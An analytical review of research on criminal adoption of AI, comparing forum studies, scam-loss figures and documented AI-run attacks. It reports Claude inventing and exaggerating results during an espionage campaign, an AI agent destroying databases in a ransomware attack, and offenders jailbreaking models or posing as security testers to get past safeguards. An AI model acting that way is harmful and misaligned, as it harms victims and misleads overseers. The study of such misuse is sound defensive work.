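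Beaumont's argument fits the law of least effort. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that the companies that investigate break-ins still find "the classics": stolen login details and attacks on unpatched equipment. This refutes the idea that AI was driving most ransomware. It is weaker evidence that AI was absent, since an investigator can find that an intruder used a stolen password but may not learn whether a chatbot helped plan the attack or write the ransom note. When the study was withdrawn, its bad figure was not replaced with a good one.

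Criminologists complained of this kind of exaggeration before ChatGPT was released. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observed that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, although many are very ordinary. They attributed this to the incentives of those involved. For instance, a company looks less careless if a brilliant attacker defeated it. They argued that the habit had distorted both criminology and security policy. Their argument supports Dupont's scepticism about sensational reports, but it cannot show how much AI has changed cybercrime since then.

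Press coverage of criminal AI also reaches offenders. In January 2025 an XSS member wrote that GhostGPT was all over the news but that he could not find it, and asked whether it existed. Another member replied that it was a Telegram bot that passed requests to a jailbroken ChatGPT. In Rogers's terms, the media provided the knowledge, while at the persuasion stage a peer made the product seem less impressive.

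### What the authors leave open

Dupont and colleagues do not predict how quickly criminals will adopt AI. They cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency intelligence firm, that AI makes online scams larger and more profitable, but say it will take more data to tell whether this is a radical shift or is limited to a few innovators and early adopters. They recommend following offenders over long periods, since their seven months of threads cannot show whether innovators' methods reach the majority.

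Dupont asked at the end of his March 2025 slides whether cybercrime could become a "multi-species" ecosystem, in which AI systems act with some autonomy alongside human offenders. The idea follows from his theory, which draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's argument that technologies should count as participants in society. Such an ecosystem would be the clearest case of a step change, and diffusion theory is poorly suited to explaining it, because Rogers studied people who choose whether to use a tool.

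Such systems would also blur the paper's classification of risks, which is based on where the intention lies. Type 1 risk is deliberate misuse, and Type 2 arises when a system departs from what its designers and operators want. Type 3, which Dupont and colleagues call hypothetical, is that superhuman machines escape human control. If an offender set an AI agent to defraud people and it chose victims or methods the offender had not intended, the harm would be partly Type 1 and partly Type 2. Dupont and colleagues think criminologists have something to offer on Type 1, and note that the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review published in 2025, has no criminology articles among its 1,366 references.

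### Proposals for slowing it further

If friction holds offenders back, the authorities could add more. For mainstream models, Dupont and colleagues want governments to encourage or compel AI companies to monitor their users, test their safeguards constantly, and share threat information with the authorities and competitors. Regulation designed for Type 1 risks would make these duties binding. On the forums, investigators would identify innovators and influential members, map their contacts, and set up a live warning system for promising new criminal uses.

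The more aggressive proposals would have police deliberately strengthen the change retardants. Police could discredit established sellers, flood the markets with bogus AI products, and plant stories about offenders whom AI had exposed. Buyers would then trust even working products less.

If police flooded the market with fake criminal AI tools, it would do little to stop offenders who use ChatGPT or Claude, and misuse of mainstream models was the most discussed theme in the study. These offenders can test the product themselves, so a fake WormGPT doesn't hinder them. The market was also already full of worthless products. More fakes might still help if they drove buyers back to mainstream services, where a company can see what they type and close their accounts. But some buyers would instead download models and run them privately, where AI companies can't monitor them.

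The proposals also interfere with each other. A warning system that scans forums for new products would pick up the fake products that police had planted, and so would researchers trying to measure adoption. Investigators could set their own system to ignore the fakes, but they could hardly publish a list of them. Dupont and colleagues do not discuss this problem and have not tested any of the measures.

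All of these measures try to restrain offenders. Dupont had considered a wider range in *The Governance of Cybercrime*, including the NoMoreRansom initiative, which helps ransomware victims, and programmes that steer young hackers towards security careers. Similar career programmes might suit some of the AI developers who advertised on the forums. Since Dupont expects AI to help fraud against individuals first, the most obvious gap in the 2026 proposals is protection for the targets of that fraud.

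## What other forum studies and recorded attacks show

The forum threads that Dupont and colleagues studied end on 31 July 2025. Since then, other researchers have read far more forum posts, companies have described attacks in which AI did most of the work, and the models have improved a great deal. The newer evidence is mostly consistent with Dupont's account of criminal AI tools, but it fits less well with the idea that offenders were still at the stage of experimental curiosity.

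### A larger study of open forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two coders analysed 3,203 of these, and one of the coders read more than 20,000 further discussions. A revised version of the paper adds data up to 10 July 2026, almost a year after Dupont's data end.

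The title names two extremes that roughly match the step change and the incremental shift. In the "stand-alone complex", a phrase borrowed from a Japanese science fiction series, one person can buy a set of AI agents that does the work of a whole crime gang. In "vibercrime", offenders use AI for routine coding and administration, but their business models stay the same. Hughes and colleagues saw traces of the first and much more of the second, and their main advice to policymakers and the police was not to panic.

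Hughes and colleagues cite Dupont's study and write that its results on custom-made criminal AI products align well with their own. They found that forum members asked for free access to these products and speculated about them at length, but hardly anyone reported doing anything useful with them. Interest declined from early 2024 as people turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year, jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for a week at most, so Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards hinder offenders even when some people get around them.

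This agreement is more convincing because the samples differ. Dupont and colleagues relied heavily on forums that restrict membership, whereas Hughes and colleagues used forums that anyone can join. But Collier had already argued in 2022 that people exaggerate how sophisticated cybercrime is, so at least one of the three started out as a sceptic.

However, they explain the slow uptake differently. Dupont emphasises distrust, contradictory advice and fear of surveillance, while Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill seldom held cybercriminals back. Scripts, website templates and fraud methods already circulate ready-made, and a beginner gets further by copying one than by asking a chatbot to write it. Managing customers, avoiding detection and cashing out are harder. If this is right, AI that writes code would change cybercrime less than one might expect, however good it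 became. AI agents that handled the harder tasks would matter more, but the researchers found almost no discussion of them up to the end of 2025.

Where offenders did use AI regularly, the work was mostly dull. They filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, produced cheap e-books, ran social media bots and kept up conversations in romance scams. One person who sold sexual content under a false identity described replying in a cloned voice and using a deepfake on a video call when a customer demanded proof.

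Dupont's study was likely to miss much of this. It left out threads on intimate images, and a search for "malicious uses" of AI may not find a discussion of blog income. Hughes and colleagues could see how much the search method matters because they sampled threads in three ways. A language model picked most of the threads, and the rest came from random sampling, some of it stratified by topic. They had asked the model for discussions of vibe coding, and its selection consisted overwhelmingly of these. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums but absent from the model's selection. Dupont and colleagues had no random sample to compare with their AI search results.

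Both teams also draw conclusions from what forum members don't talk about. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling tools and guides for it. This is reasonable for specialised tools, but people can buy OpenAI's products without going through a forum, and members who asked for custom bots were generally told to use the mainstream product.

In a possible counterexample from their own data, threads about automated article writing peaked soon after ChatGPT came out and then declined steadily. The researchers think this may reflect successful adoption, since people had less to ask once the methods worked. This shows why it is risky to treat a small number of relevant conversations as a sign of slow adoption, as Dupont and colleagues did.

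### Fraud discussions on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues looked for mentions of AI at six stages of the fraud business. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one stage. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions and found at least one in 1,102 posts and comments.

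| Stage | What members discuss | AI mentions | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique sharing | Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | False documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

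Mentions of AI became roughly twenty times as frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but nobody in the execution community mentioned it until May 2024, and nobody in the extraction community did until February 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues concluded that AI had spread among people who build tools and exchange knowledge but had barely reached the later stages of fraud. This supports Dupont's view that adoption is slow, at least in those later stages.

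The execution and extraction communities had only eight of the 1,102 mentions partly because they are small. Even if their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the three middle stages, they would have produced only about 25 mentions. The stages also describe a community's topic, which may differ from what its members are doing. A fraudster who wants help with a phishing email written by ChatGPT would probably ask in the general fraud community, where the post would count as technique sharing. The search terms also did not include the bare word "AI", so the totals are probably too low for every stage.

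The result for the hacking community is harder to reconcile with Dupont's verdict. Posts about AI there drew no more comments than other posts, whereas in the communities that deal in stolen data they drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues infer that AI was still a novelty in the stolen-data communities but had become routine in the hacking community, which would mean that its members were well past curiosity. But comment counts are an indirect measure, and the comparison for the hacking community used only 135 AI posts. An ordinary number of comments could also mean that readers found AI no more interesting than other subjects. The result also doesn't show whether AI had already become routine by the first half of 2025, the period Dupont studied.

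The two studies' findings on products agree. ChatGPT had 375 matches on Dread, compared with a combined 109 for WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names. However, Dupont's sample also included threads from Dread, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

### What scam losses can show

Researchers can learn from forum posts what offenders think of AI, but little about how much victims lose. The best-known estimate of losses, which Chainalysis made and Garcia (2026) reported in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, is that scammers stole a record $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

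The $17 billion is partly a projection. Payments in cryptocurrency leave a public record, and Chainalysis adds up what flowed into addresses it has linked to scams. According to Investment Executive, the company had counted at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more addresses. That would be an increase of 21%, the same as when its figure for 2024 rose from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. The revisions can be much larger. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion.

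Comparing the projected $17 billion with the $9.9 billion first reported for 2024 would therefore be misleading. Comparing the two first counts, or the two later figures, gives a rise of about 40%. That is still a large rise, but it does not show how much AI contributed. Garcia's main example is a wave of text messages telling Americans that they owe a road toll. The same message can go to millions of people, so the fraud could work without AI.

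Chainalysis did try to isolate the effect of AI, by comparing scams with and without blockchain links to AI vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that those with links took in $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken in by those without. AI may well have made the linked operations more profitable, but large, well-organised gangs are also more likely to buy AI services, and they would earn more than small ones either way. The comparison also misclassifies scammers who use a free chatbot or pay for one by card, because neither leaves a link on the blockchain. Separating the effect of AI from that of size would require following the same operations before and after they started using AI, or comparing operations of similar size.

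Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency tracing to companies and governments, so it benefits when people worry about cryptocurrency crime. Its figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check how it assigns addresses to scammers. Dupont and colleagues were right to treat its evidence on AI with caution.

Official figures have the opposite weakness, since they depend on what victims notice. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. They put reported US losses from all cyber-enabled crime at $16.6 billion in 2024. If the two years are comparable, AI-enabled fraud accounts for about a twentieth of reported losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a machine wrote the email that deceived them. But some victims may also mistake a skilled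 human impostor for a deepfake.

### Attacks carried out by AI agents

A single well-documented attack can prove that something is possible, no matter how many forum members doubt it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in.

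The campaign succeeded against only a handful of its targets. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work the AI did, not its success rate. A state-backed espionage group is also a poor guide to the people on Dupont's forums, who have less money and need to make a profit.

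Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is closer to Dupont's subject. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) described what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent broke into an exposed server, collected passwords, moved on to an organisation's production database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then destroyed entire databases. When one of its logins failed, it issued a working fix 31 seconds later. Clark took this speed and the running explanations in the attack code as evidence that no human was typing the commands.

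None of the individual techniques was new, and people did more than "start to finish" implies. Clark told the news site CyberScoop that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also used a database password that it had not found in the victim's systems, which suggests that somebody had supplied it.

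The operator does not seem to have been very good at extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note matches an example used throughout developer documentation. The address works, but Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had repeated it from its training data. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that an analyst at Expel, another security company, thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled.

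This is probably the best evidence so far that AI lets people carry out attacks beyond their own ability. It also fits Hughes and colleagues' argument that the technical work is only part of the business, because the agent could wreck a company's data but may not have earned its operator anything. When CyberScoop published its article, Sysdig had seen no other victims, though it has since reported that the same attacker deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models.

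### How far such attacks have spread

Anthropic has also published two broader reviews of people who misused Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

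Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live attacks, whereas earlier such people had mainly used it to prepare. Most misuse was still preparation. About 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network after a break-in.

The malware figure gives some reason to question forum members' doubts about AI-written malware. But it does not refute Dupont's expectation that AI would help scams first, because the sample covers only accounts banned under Anthropic's rules on cyber misuse. The researchers also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe offenders in general.

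Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

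These cases show individuals and small groups doing what used to require a team. They are weaker evidence about novices, because some of the people involved, though they had few resources, were not beginners. The activist built a custom scanner to find exposed access keys, and two members of a Chinese-speaking group in the same report were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic also cautions that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The cases are compatible with the findings of Hughes and colleagues, who studied more ordinary offenders over much of the same period and found newcomers still complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI.

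Anthropic has mixed incentives for publicising misuse of its models. Doing so draws attention to a weakness in its product, but also advertises how capable the product is and how closely the company watches it. Anthropic can see prompts and account activity that forum researchers cannot, but only for its own models and only when it detects the misuse.

### The effect of stronger models

Newer models are far better than those whose code forum members criticised in early 2025. Guru and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, finds and exploits software flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers.

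The 2026 data from Hughes and colleagues show offenders responding to better models. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it mostly for the ordinary software an illegal business needs, and it worked well mainly for people who could already program. Even so, this is no longer experimental curiosity, and Dupont's verdict, which may have been fair for the first half of 2025, went out of date within months.

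The complaints also changed. Forum members now often announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work. Members had also begun to discuss using agents, mostly for administration and running bots. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of work the real constraint on cybercrime.

Distrust persisted but did not prevent any of this. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams that offered cheap access to Claude. Anthropic describes one reseller that secretly connected customers to a different model while its software stole their login details. The forum members Dupont studied had feared this kind of betrayal in 2025, but a year later enough people were willing to buy from such sellers to sustain a business.

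Offenders have probably not yet shown what they could do with the best models. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos, though it can report only the misuse it detects. It says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to help with attacks.
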